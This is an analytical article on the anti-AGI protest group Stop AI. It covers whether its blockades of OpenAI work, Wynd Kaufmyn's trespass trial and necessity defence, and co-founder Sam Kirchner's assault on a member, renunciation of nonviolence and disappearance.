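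Tiny protests occasionally grow very fast. Four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, on 1 February 1960, and within months tens of thousands of people had joined sit-ins across the South. The Greensboro store began serving black customers at the counter that July. Those students had two advantages that Stop AI lacks. Millions of black Southerners lived under segregation and didn't need to be persuaded that it was real. The store could also end the protest by serving black customers, whereas OpenAI could satisfy Stop AI only by closing down.

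### Did Just Stop Oil win?

In its proposal, Stop AI says that Just Stop Oil, involving far less than 1% of the population, pressured the British Parliament into issuing no new oil and gas licences. If that were true, it would be better evidence than any revolution, because Just Stop Oil used blockades in a rich democracy to change policy on an industry.

There is little evidence that Just Stop Oil caused Britain's change in policy. After the group began blocking oil terminals in the spring of 2022, the Conservative government did the opposite of what the protesters wanted. It opened a new licensing round that October, later issued dozens of licences, and passed tougher laws against disruptive protests.

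The policy changed because Labour, which had promised in 2023 to issue no new licences, took power in July 2024. Just Stop Oil may have helped by keeping oil in the news. But Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had told its protesters to go home and supported tougher sentences for them. He had other reasons for the promise, including years of lawful campaigning on climate change and a 2021 report from the International Energy Agency, which found that the world would need no new oil and gas fields on a path to net zero emissions by 2050.

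Just Stop Oil declared victory in March 2025 and announced that it would end its protests. The win was incomplete even then, because existing licences remained valid, and that November the government said it would allow some new production on or next to existing fields. Stopping new licences was a much easier demand than Stop AI's, because it left existing oil companies in business and one of Britain's two largest parties was willing to adopt it. Neither large American party supports a permanent ban on AGI.

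Protests against nuclear power may be a closer comparison, because they also opposed a technology that people feared could cause a catastrophe. In February 1975 about 28,000 people, many of them local farmers and winegrowers, occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl in West Germany. The station was never built. Two years later, police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied a site at Seabrook in New Hampshire. The owners cancelled one of the two planned reactors, largely because of its cost, but finished the other, which opened in 1990. So occupations sometimes work, but both of these involved far more people than Stop AI has ever had, and both took place where the builders had to work.

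Stop AI admits that civil disobedience may fail, but says "it is worth trying if we are all going to die". That is a fair reason to try something with a low chance of success, but it applies equally to lobbying and lawful marches. A group of 20 can't do everything, and members who are in court or in jail have less time to recruit. To justify the blockades, Stop AI would need evidence that they work better than the alternatives, and none of its sources provides it.

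### Does "never" explain the blockades?

If the demand for a permanent ban led to the blockades, other groups with permanent demands should be more likely to break the law than groups with milder demands. The table compares some of these groups.

| Who | Demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI | Blockades, lawful protests, vigils |
| Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence | A bill in Congress |
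| ControlAI | Making it a crime to create superintelligence, with no end date given | Lobbying and advertising |
| PauseAI | A temporary pause | Lawful protests |
| Just Stop Oil | No new oil and gas licences | Roadblocks and blockades |
| Reichstadter in 2022 | Action on climate change; abortion rights | A hunger strike, occupying a bridge, chaining himself to a fence |

PauseAI fits the pattern. PauseAI US turns away signs that might suggest violence and assigns a volunteer to make sure protesters don't block the pavement, according to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. ControlAI is an exception, because its demand is about as absolute as Stop AI's, yet it doesn't even organise demonstrations, as Transformer notes. It hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit in 2023 and persuaded British legislators to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

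Reichstadter is the best test of whether a protester's demands determine his methods, because he has campaigned for several causes. His methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, although his demands changed a great deal. Even at Anthropic, he demanded that the company stop immediately, which a supporter of a temporary pause could also have demanded.

On the day members chain the doors, a permanent ban and a pause would both require OpenAI to stop work immediately. Someone who wanted AGI banned forever but expected it to take another century would have no reason to hurry and could write to Congress instead.

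The belief that AGI is close does give a reason to hurry, and members often mention it. In its July 2025 press release, Stop AI says that AGI should "never be built" and that "the danger might well be imminent". In its proposal, the group argues that it can accept being wrong if AGI takes longer than expected, but not if AGI arrives within a year or two. It adds that members' criminal records won't matter if everyone is dead. Kaufmyn asked reporters what they would do if they believed, as she did, that extinction might be one to three years away.

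Fear of imminent extinction explains the blockades better than the demand for a permanent ban does, but it can't be the whole explanation. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has also urged activists to take the possibility of extinction very seriously. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that a 2024 documentary shows Elmore describing an urgent timeline. Yet Elmore expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter over their plans to break the law. People who share this fear can disagree about whether breaking the law would help.

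Stop AI's founders differed most clearly from PauseAI in their belief in civil disobedience. Fear of imminent AGI probably made them more willing to go to jail, but not everyone involved shared that fear. Ellen helped organise the October 2024 sit-in even though he thought the idea of AGI arriving within a year made no sense.

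## What happened when the blockades came to court?

Wynd Kaufmyn, the first member of Stop AI to stand trial, did not deny blocking OpenAI's doors but argued that she had done it to prevent a greater harm, human extinction. Under California law, this defence depended on how close the danger was and whether she could have fought it lawfully, so the San Francisco jury had no reason to consider whether a ban on AGI should be permanent. It convicted her of four misdemeanours in June 2026, and she went to jail that August.

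### The sit-in of 22 February 2025

That Saturday, members of Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors, and invited everyone who agreed to join in. Before the police arrived, Guido Reichstadter made the group's legal argument. He said, according to KQED, that they had "the right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. Then he put a steel chain through the door handles and locked it.

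Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the doors, and OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to trial evidence summarised in the San Francisco District Attorney's press release *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. The protesters refused. The police cited them and cut the chain.

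Accounts differ on some details. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, wrote that three members had chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from getting to work. KQED, which had a photographer there, described people sitting in front of chained doors at a closed office, and the District Attorney's account of the chain matches this. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that prosecutors said Kaufmyn had helped to chain the entrance, while KQED mentioned only Reichstadter handling the chain. Whether she helped probably made little difference to her case, because joining the sit-in and refusing to leave was enough for the charges she faced.

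### Before the trial

Kaufmyn's four charges all came from the February sit-in. Kirchner and Reichstadter also faced charges over the 2024 blockades. All three readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business, according to KQED, and said they were going to court to raise awareness. Stop AI said that a jury of "normal people" would consider the threat of extinction from AI for the first time in history.

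The defence wanted Sam Altman as a witness. On 3 November 2025 a member of its team served him with a subpoena on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. This was an effective stunt, but it also had a legal purpose. Kaufmyn often quoted Altman's remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Under hearsay rules, her lawyer could generally use the remark to show why she was afraid, but would find it harder to use as evidence that the danger was real unless Altman repeated it in court.

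Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had not come to court and whose disappearance became public that day. Levy reported that the court postponed the trial until 5 December.

On 3 December, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, although a judge had ordered him to stay away from the premises after an earlier arrest. Police arrested him there the next day. He was still in jail without bond on 5 December, when the trial was due to begin, and the court postponed it again, to 29 January. Later that month a judge quashed the subpoena.

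The trial finally began on 1 June 2026, according to Gazetteer SF, with Kaufmyn as the only defendant. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn hoped to have Altman's subpoena reissued if the judge allowed that defence. Reports of the trial don't list Altman among the witnesses.

### The verdict and the sentence

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the conviction on 9 June. The charges sound more violent than the sit-in was, because the law on dispersing covers much more than riots.

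| Charge | Section of the Penal Code | Roughly what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing people at a business open to the public, and refusing to leave when asked |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct a lawful business there |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful |
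| Refusing to disperse at a riot | 409 | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful order to leave |

The trespass charge depends on what the intruder meant to do, so it could apply even though OpenAI's offices were closed. The charge of interfering with a business fits a closed office less well.

On 22 June Judge Michael Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She would serve seven, starting on 14 August, because each day served counts as two. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The sentence was lighter than the 30 days or so she had guessed before the trial, and far below the maximum of a year.

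Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly. The section of the law behind the charge exempts people whose activities on the premises are protected by the state or federal constitution, and the judge may have relied on this exemption.

The District Attorney and Local News Matters both listed the charge among the convictions, but they were describing the verdict, which is consistent with Begert dismissing the charge afterwards. In August Democracy Now! still named it as one of the reasons Kaufmyn was in jail, probably because its staff were relying on the June verdict. The trespass conviction also involves intent to interfere with a business, so the two charges are easy to confuse. Most likely, the jury convicted her on four charges and the judge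 sentenced her on three, but this depends on her own lawyer's account.

Mishaan also planned to challenge the stay-away order at the next court date. Her complaint was reasonable, because police had told the protesters they could lawfully continue a few feet from the doors, and an order to keep 20 yards away would bar Kaufmyn from that spot. Nobody seems to have reported how the challenge ended, and there is no public report of an appeal against the conviction.

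Reichstadter was free by 1 June, when he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, and he had not yet stood trial when she was sentenced. Since then, neither prosecutors nor Stop AI seems to have said publicly whether his charges still stand. Many reports called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but Reichstadter had spent time in the same county's jail about eight months earlier. It is more accurate to call her the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest.

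Going to jail brought Kaufmyn far more publicity than her poorly attended press conference on the day the trial opened. In August, news outlets in Britain and Israel covered her jailing, and Democracy Now! broadcast a statement she recorded from jail. IBTimes UK reported that she was willing to be locked up to "sound the alarm".

### What Kaufmyn had to prove

Necessity excuses someone who broke the law because obeying it would have been worse. The usual textbook example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction, known as CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things:

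1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her actions did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

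The defence fails unless she shows that each of these is more likely true than not.

In court, Kaufmyn had to supply evidence of an emergency, which reverses the burden of proof in Stop AI's main argument. The group says that developers must prove AGI will stay safe forever, and at the February sit-in Kirchner complained that OpenAI had no such proof. But a lack of proof that something is safe does not prove that there is an emergency.

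Two of the requirements were easy for her to meet. She had spent 40 years teaching at a community college, and nobody could seriously blame her for the danger from AI. A chain on the doors of a closed office is also a trivial danger compared with human extinction. Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", but her press release's account of the sit-in doesn't mention anyone being hurt or put at risk.

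**Was it an emergency?** Extinction would certainly be a significant harm, and a threat can be an emergency without being more likely than not. A 20% chance of a block of flats collapsing tonight would be an emergency, and Stop AI's members often quote Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 20% chance that AI wipes people out. The difficulty is that California courts have described necessity as being about harm in the immediate future, whereas Kaufmyn spoke in November 2025 of a credible risk within one to three years.

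She could reply that the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before the harm itself. A ship that is an hour away from an iceberg and takes an hour to turn is already in an emergency. Reichstadter made a similar argument before his December arrest, writing that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which people can still stop the race to superintelligence.

A ship's captain knows roughly how long the ship takes to turn, but Stop AI had no particular reason to think that 22 February 2025 was the last chance to act, or even that it mattered more than the day before. If not knowing the deadline were enough to create an emergency, every day since the group's first blockade would have been one, and anyone who shared its fears could have chained the doors on any of those days.

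The police offered Kaufmyn a lawful alternative on the spot, which was to protest on the pavement. She could also have lobbied Congress, as ControlAI does, or organised lawful marches, as PauseAI does. She could object that lawful methods are too slow, which would be a serious objection if extinction were really a year away. But a blockade that works by getting attention is also slow, because the public still has to be persuaded and lawmakers still have to act. She would have needed evidence that blocking the doors could achieve something in time that protesting on the pavement could not.

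**Did she believe that the blockade was necessary, and was that reasonable?** The instruction is about whether Kaufmyn believed the blockade was necessary to prevent extinction, not whether she sincerely feared extinction, which few people would doubt. Stop AI blocks doors mainly to get attention, in the hope that other people will then prevent the harm, so its members may not think that a blockade by itself will prevent anything. Even a juror who found the fear reasonable could doubt that locking an empty office would make anyone safer.

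A supporter might answer that about eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which is surely worth a trespass. That is a respectable ethical argument, though it depends on a guess about the effect of a blockade that nobody can check, and a protest that annoyed the public might raise the risk. It would excuse too much if the law accepted it, because anyone who feared a nuclear war or a pandemic could use the same calculation to justify almost any minor crime. The instruction avoids this by requiring that the act be necessary, so a tiny chance of helping is not enough.

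A 1998 California case shows the kind of situation in which the necessity defence makes sense. James Eichorn, a homeless man, slept outside in Santa Ana, which banned camping in public. An appeal court ruled that he should have been allowed to argue necessity, because there was evidence that the shelters were full. He needed to sleep that night, he had nowhere lawful to do it, and breaking the ban solved the problem immediately. Kaufmyn's situation differed in all these respects, even though the harm she feared was vastly greater.

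### Why courts often reject necessity in protest cases

The best-known American ruling on this is *United States v. Schoon*, decided in 1991 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. About 30 people had gone into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American aid to El Salvador's government. They chanted "keep America's tax dollars out of El Salvador" and splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet. Kaufmyn had also protested against American policy in Central America over the years, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report on her jailing.

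The court drew a line between direct and indirect civil disobedience. In direct civil disobedience, people break the very law they object to, or stop officials from carrying it out in a particular case. A black student who sat at a whites-only lunch counter in defiance of a segregation law was doing this. In indirect civil disobedience, people break some other law to make their point. The Tucson protesters had nothing against the rules on obstructing tax offices. The court held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, and gave three main reasons:

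- A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as a harm for this purpose.
- The protest can't prevent the harm by itself, because someone else has to decide to change the policy.
- Protesters always have a lawful alternative, because they can ask Congress to change its mind.

By this definition the blockade of OpenAI was indirect too, since Kaufmyn had no objection to the law of trespass. But the court's reasons fit her case less well than they fit the Tucson protest. Congress has not forbidden OpenAI to build AGI, but it never adopted a policy that OpenAI should. Protesters in a tax office could not have stopped any money from reaching El Salvador, whereas people who block an AI company's doors are at least obstructing the company they accuse. That might make a real difference on a working day, in a building that staff had to use, but this blockade made almost none because it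 took place on a Saturday, when the office was closed.

The point about lawful alternatives applies fully to Stop AI, because the group wants a law and anyone may petition a legislature to pass one. The Ninth Circuit thought it was enough that Congress might change its mind, however unlikely that was. This is the most questionable part of the ruling. If a catastrophe were a few months away and Congress refused to act, a petition that was almost certain to fail would hardly be an adequate alternative, yet the court's rule would still deny the defence. The rule's advantage is that judges don't have to decide which political causes are urgent enough to excuse a crime.

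*Schoon* does not bind California's courts on questions of state law, but they can still find its reasoning persuasive. A California appeal court has also rejected the necessity defense in the case of Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist who had led protesters onto farms in Sonoma County. A summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, explains that he still won part of his appeal on other grounds.

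The trial judge had stopped Hsiung from arguing that he made an honest mistake about the law. Such a mistake is normally no excuse, but some crimes require a specific intent, such as the intent to interfere with a lawful business, and a mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked it. Hsiung had asked a law professor and a former prosecutor, who told him that his plan was lawful. The appeal court ruled that the jury should have heard this. It reversed his conspiracy conviction and one trespass conviction but upheld another for trespass, according to Notice Registry, a website that tracks court filings.

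This argument looks more promising for Stop AI than necessity does. One of Kaufmyn's convictions was for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, the crime Duane Morris gives as an example. Reichstadter spoke of a "right of necessity" just before he locked the doors, which is some evidence that the group thought it was acting lawfully. But a slogan shouted at a protest is much weaker evidence of good faith than written advice from two lawyers. Members had also said they expected to be arrested and were ready to go to jail, which could suggest that they knew they were breaking the law. The argument would probably not help with the charges of unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

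Protesters do sometimes win. In 1987 a judge in Massachusetts let Abbie Hoffman, Amy Carter and 13 others argue necessity after a protest against CIA recruitment at a university, and the jury acquitted them. In 2008 an English jury cleared six Greenpeace activists who had climbed the chimney of a coal power station and painted on it. They argued that they had a "lawful excuse" under English law because they were protecting property from climate change, and the NASA scientist James Hansen testified for them. Kaufmyn's lawyer tried something similar with an expert on AI.

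### Did the jury consider necessity?

The expert was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and AI researcher. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jury had convicted her on every charge "given the testimony we had from" him. Gazetteer SF reported her remark but did not describe Russell's testimony, and no account of it seems to be public.

Russell's testimony suggests that the judge was at least willing to hear about the risks of AI. Kaufmyn admitted sitting in front of a door, and an AI expert could add little on that point. Russell's evidence would have been most useful for showing that a reasonable person could fear extinction. Judges don't always allow such evidence. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from testifying about extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony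 on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She said that he could testify "to the risks I've found credible". But extinction mattered less in Musk's case, which was about promises and money.

The other evidence that the jury considered the necessity defence comes from ynet, which reported that jurors were not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. This may be accurate, or the journalist may just have meant that they convicted her. Gazetteer SF reported that the judge had not yet decided whether to allow the defence when the trial opened.

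A judge can also hear the evidence for necessity and then refuse to let the jury consider it. Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), a transcript from a case about animals, shows a judge rejecting the defence's argument more than 900 pages into the record. This could have happened to Kaufmyn, but her surprise suggests it didn't, because she evidently thought Russell's testimony could have led to an acquittal. It is more likely than not that the jury considered necessity, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

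A San Francisco jury reached a similar result that summer in the case of seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over the war in Gaza and cited a "real, ongoing emergency" in their defence. The jury convicted them of misdemeanours but split 10 to 2 on a felony conspiracy charge, KTVU reported in *San Francisco 'Golden Gate 26' protesters guilty on misdemeanors*.

### What a verdict could settle

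Kaufmyn said that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans". But the verdict doesn't show that the jurors dismissed the danger, because juries don't give reasons. If the judge didn't let them consider the necessity defense, they had to ignore the danger. If he did, all 12 could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted her because she could have moved to the pavement.

An acquittal would have been just as hard to interpret. It would have been great publicity for Stop AI and might have encouraged more people to block doors, but it would not have set a precedent for other courts or stopped OpenAI from building AGI.

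No verdict could have settled whether AGI should be banned permanently, because the necessity defence depended on how imminent the harm was. A defendant who wanted only a six-month pause, but had good evidence that a disaster was days away, would have had a much better defence than Kaufmyn, while one who wanted AGI banned forever but did not expect it for a century would have had none. Stop AI's other objections to AGI, such as the loss of work and purpose, would not have helped her either, because nobody claimed that those losses were about to happen on 22 February 2025 and that a chain on a door would prevent them.

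The necessity defense is even in some tension with a permanent ban. It excuses breaking the law only while an emergency lasts, whereas a permanent ban is meant for the time after any emergency, when people might otherwise think it safe to start again. To defend the blockade, Kaufmyn had to show that the danger was close. Nothing Stop AI could prove about February 2025 would establish that the danger would never go away, which it has to show to defend the ban.

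The group chose Russell as a witness, though he doesn't share its demand for a permanent ban. He has backed the Future of Life Institute's conditional ban. He could still be the right witness for Kaufmyn, because she needed someone to explain why AI is dangerous now.

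## What broke in November 2025?

Stop AI wrote in its proposal, "We will never turn violent," and promised to condemn anyone who did. In November 2025 it condemned one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. According to the group, he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and a few days later he disappeared. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors in case he attacked them. No attack took place, and Kirchner has not given his side of the story.

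### The pledge

The pledge applied to partners as well as members. Remmelt Ellen, the group's adviser, wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the group refused to work with any activist who did not plan to be peaceful.

But Stop AI also gave its members a reason to go very far. It argued in the proposal that if AGI might be only a year or two away, people had to do "everything possible, short of violence" to stop it. Ruling out violence was the only limit in that argument.

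The group's language made the limit harder to defend. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the group, collected examples in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Stop AI said its blockades were meant to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone". In October 2024 Kirchner said on a podcast that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. A month earlier Guido Reichstadter, the other main founder, had written that if the world treated AGI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head".

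Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a murder if nothing gentler will work. So anyone who took the word "murder" literally, and decided that peaceful protest had failed, was close to an argument for violence. They would still need to believe that violence would work, and Stop AI said in its proposal that violence would not. Killing a few engineers would hardly stop an industry, and it would probably turn the public against the movement.

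### Two founders lose their places

In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI listed Reichstadter and Kirchner as co-founders and gave journalists their phone numbers. Four months later, both were out of the group, at least formally.

Reichstadter was the first to leave. Morgan reported that he left in August amid internal disputes, while the group said in an April 2026 post that it had removed him. Both accounts may describe the same event, since people often leave an organisation when it is about to remove them. Stop AI also had a reason to prefer the word "removed" in April, because reporters were asking about its links to violence after an attack on Sam Altman's home. Neither account explains what the disputes were about.

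In the same post, which Goldman quoted, Stop AI said that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". "Statements" could refer to posts like Reichstadter's about bullets, but the group didn't say so. Whatever happened in August, Reichstadter stayed close to the group's members. He spoke beside Wynd Kaufmyn at a press conference on 21 November, and KQED still called him a member when police arrested him in December.

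Kirchner's influence was shrinking too. Ellen wrote afterwards that Kirchner had "panicked often in the months before" and that some organisers had a stern talk with him. According to Ellen, people then agreed that he should give up the influential role he had held early on. Kirchner had insisted that Stop AI be democratic and that members could vote people in or out.

On 28 October the members elected Matthew Hall as leader. Hall had joined only that year, and he wanted a more hopeful message than "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". He later said that he and others had not fully supported Kirchner's gloomy messaging, and he thought this made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

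For Stop AI, Kirchner had moved from Seattle and, according to Techdirt, spent four months in a homeless shelter. The group had about four full-time members, and KQED reported that most of its members had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. In a group like that, someone who lost an argument about slogans could also lose their friends.

### From 16 to 22 November

The crisis began at a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November. Hall and Kaufmyn have both said that Kirchner quarrelled with the others over the wording of a message for a coming demonstration, then left, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. Morgan also reports that Kirchner stormed out, frustrated that the group was abandoning its more radical message. It is less clear whether the disputed words were for a banner. Morgan mentions an earlier banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All", but doesn't say that anyone argued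 about it that day.

By Hall's account, Kirchner came back that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about how he might spend it, and Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn didn't see this happen, but she and Hall both say she went with him to hospital, where staff checked him for concussion. Hall later showed a reporter his discharge form. The form doesn't prove who hit him, but Stop AI said Kirchner accepted responsibility, and Ellen wrote that he apologised.

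Some reports say Kirchner wanted the money for weapons. Transformer wrote that the member he assaulted had stopped him from trying to buy them. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, wrote that the member had refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's funds. In its own statement, Stop AI said only that Kirchner's behaviour and remarks made the victim fear he "might procure a weapon". Kirchner had just announced that he would carry out his own idea for the demonstration, so he may have wanted the money for that.

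Hall says that on Monday Kirchner apologised but was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and had lost faith in peaceful methods. He recalls Kirchner saying "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Nobody else has reported hearing the remark. As Hall recalls it, the remark does not threaten anyone, but it was alarming from a man who had just hit a colleague. Hall and Kaufmyn say that members then called the San Francisco police, without result.

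Stop AI gave a slightly different timetable in its statement. The group said that members met Kirchner later on the day of the assault and that he agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. If the assault was on Sunday evening, that meeting must have been late at night, unless the group meant the conversation on Monday.

The group then expelled him but did not publish the exact date. It kept the matter private for the next few days because it didn't think he was armed or an immediate threat. Organisers checked in with him every day, according to Ellen, and last had contact on the evening of Thursday 20 November. City Journal wrote that he vanished two days after the assault, but by the group's dates the gap was at least four days.

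Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI." He was due in court that day over the blockades. Techdirt found a press release that listed him among the speakers at an 8 a.m. press conference on the courthouse steps. In it he called letting OpenAI build superintelligence "equivalent to allowing the murder [of] people I love". Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke without him. He missed the hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

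Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. Ellen wrote that he had left his laptop and phone behind, and Morgan reports that his bicycle and camping gear were gone. The group called the police again and warned the major AI companies.

Much of this account comes from WIRED's report, which Matrice Jacobine (2025) copied to an online forum, along with the groups' statements, in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*. Just before 11 a.m., police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. On a recording of police radio, an officer or dispatcher named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. That afternoon OpenAI told employees to stay inside. It sent them three pictures of the man and told them to take off their badges when they left the building and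 not to wear clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

Accounts of the threat conflict. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said the next day that it was "unaware of any specific threat", although its own members had made some of the emergency calls. Perhaps other people reported the murder threat, or a worried description became more definite as people passed it on. City Journal wrote that it was unclear whether the man near the offices was Kirchner.

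OpenAI told staff that "our information" showed an interest in harming them, but that information may have come from Stop AI's warning. If so, the police alert, the company's message and the group's fears are not separate pieces of evidence, and all three might go back to Kirchner's conversations with Hall.

### The public statement

Stop AI named Kirchner in a public statement on Saturday 22 November. Transformer dated the statement to Friday, but KQED, Techdirt and City Journal give the 22nd. The group disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said it wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence. It therefore kept its promise to condemn violence, even though the news was bound to embarrass it.

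Members then addressed Kirchner directly in the statement. They said they cared about him, asked him to let them know he was okay, and told him that as far as they knew he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

A forum user called Jason called that ending "really inappropriate", because hundreds of people had just spent a day afraid that the group's co-founder might hurt them. He also objected to the remark about a line, writing that Kirchner's time working on AI "in any capacity has to be over". Another user thought the group just meant that Kirchner hadn't harmed anyone yet, but Stop AI had said a few paragraphs earlier that he had assaulted someone. Ellen said he had advised the organisers to change the statement before publishing it, and they hadn't.

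The group probably meant only that its campaign would go on, and was perhaps also taking a dig at PauseAI. But Jason's criticism was fair. A frightened OpenAI employee needed to hear that Stop AI was trying to calm things down, and so did Kirchner, who had reportedly lost patience with the movement's slow progress. Ellen thought he was in a mental health crisis and might kill himself.

### What has happened to Kirchner since

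Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman, and there has been no public report since then of him being found. Kaufmyn suspected that Kirchner had gone camping. In early December 2025, police were warning that he could be armed and dangerous, according to the San Francisco Standard, which Techdirt quoted. His missing camping gear fits Kaufmyn's guess best, but it doesn't show what he intended or whether he is still alive.

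### Did talk of extinction radicalise him?

Weiss-Blatt argues that it did, because talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. Almost any act looks justified if it might save everyone. She had raised this concern before Kirchner disappeared. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether the movement was "creating the next Unabomber", after the American who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. She also kept a copy of a podcast interview, later deleted by the host, in which Kirchner said he was willing to die for the cause.

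City Journal made a similar argument, calling Kirchner a possible "righteous assassin". It described a protest where someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. The warning signs of radicalisation it listed included a disaffected young person and a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes".

The second sign fits Stop AI better in 2024 than in November 2025. By that November, the members had chosen a leader who wanted to frighten people less, and Kirchner was angry about the change. Much of the evidence in both articles is Kirchner's own words, which show what he believed but not whether the group's rhetoric changed him or he helped make it so extreme.

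*You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it ignorant to think that warnings of extinction inevitably lead to violence. It points out that environmentalism is a much older and larger cause, and that "eco-terrorism" has nearly always meant damage to property. Kaufmyn also shows that people can hold such beliefs peacefully. She gave reporters her warning about the next one to three years on the morning Kirchner vanished.

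But a message can be dangerous even if almost everyone who hears it stays peaceful. A documentary made with Stop AI had about 60,000 views before its producer took it down. If such a film turned one viewer in 100,000 violent, the expected number of violent people would be 0.6. So neither the many peaceful believers nor one troubled man can settle whether Weiss-Blatt is right.

The technology site Futurism noted that AI executives such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei can sound like doomers too. A frightened person may well find Altman's "lights out" remark more convincing than the same warning from a protester.

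### Did fear and despair break one man?

Kirchner's friends describe him as close to collapse. Kaufmyn told Morgan she could see he was "really depressed". Several people who knew him said he was terrified AI would kill his sister, and Ellen wrote that he expected it within one to three years. Sorgen, a fellow activist who had become deeply depressed while protesting nuclear weapons as a young woman, sometimes talked to him about toning it down and taking a breath.

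Ellen blamed a theory he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. As Ellen described it, the theory is that within a few years a model could start improving itself and then take over the world in one go. That is why he objected to talk of extinction by 2027. But Kirchner could have found a similar warning in Stop AI's own proposal, which says that AI could begin improving itself "any moment now". Ellen's thread also turned into an attack on ideologies he dislikes. Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, complained that it started by asking for less apocalyptic talk and ended with apocalyptic talk from Ellen himself.

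Despair explains the timing better than rhetoric alone. Kirchner had used the same frightening language for at least a year without hitting anyone, as far as is publicly known. But by November he had lost his influence, his group was dropping his message, and his trial was near. The quarrel came 19 days after Hall's election. Someone who believes that his sister has a year or two to live, and that his friends have stopped warning people, might panic even if nobody had ever encouraged him to be violent.

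His friends have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it attributes the crisis mainly to his health and not to their campaign. None of them has mentioned a diagnosis. The explanation is also compatible with Weiss-Blatt's argument, because she worries about people who are vulnerable in this way.

### Did the group's safeguards work?

Stop AI's members refused Kirchner the money, reported him to the police twice, expelled him and warned the companies he might attack. City Journal was otherwise harsh about the group but credited it with raising the alarm. It thought an assassination could have happened if his friends had ignored the danger.

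Nobody can know whether the members' warning prevented an attack, because Kirchner may never have planned one. The members didn't know his plans either. Their warning gave OpenAI an anxious afternoon and made a possibly suicidal man the target of a police search, but people could have died if they had said nothing.

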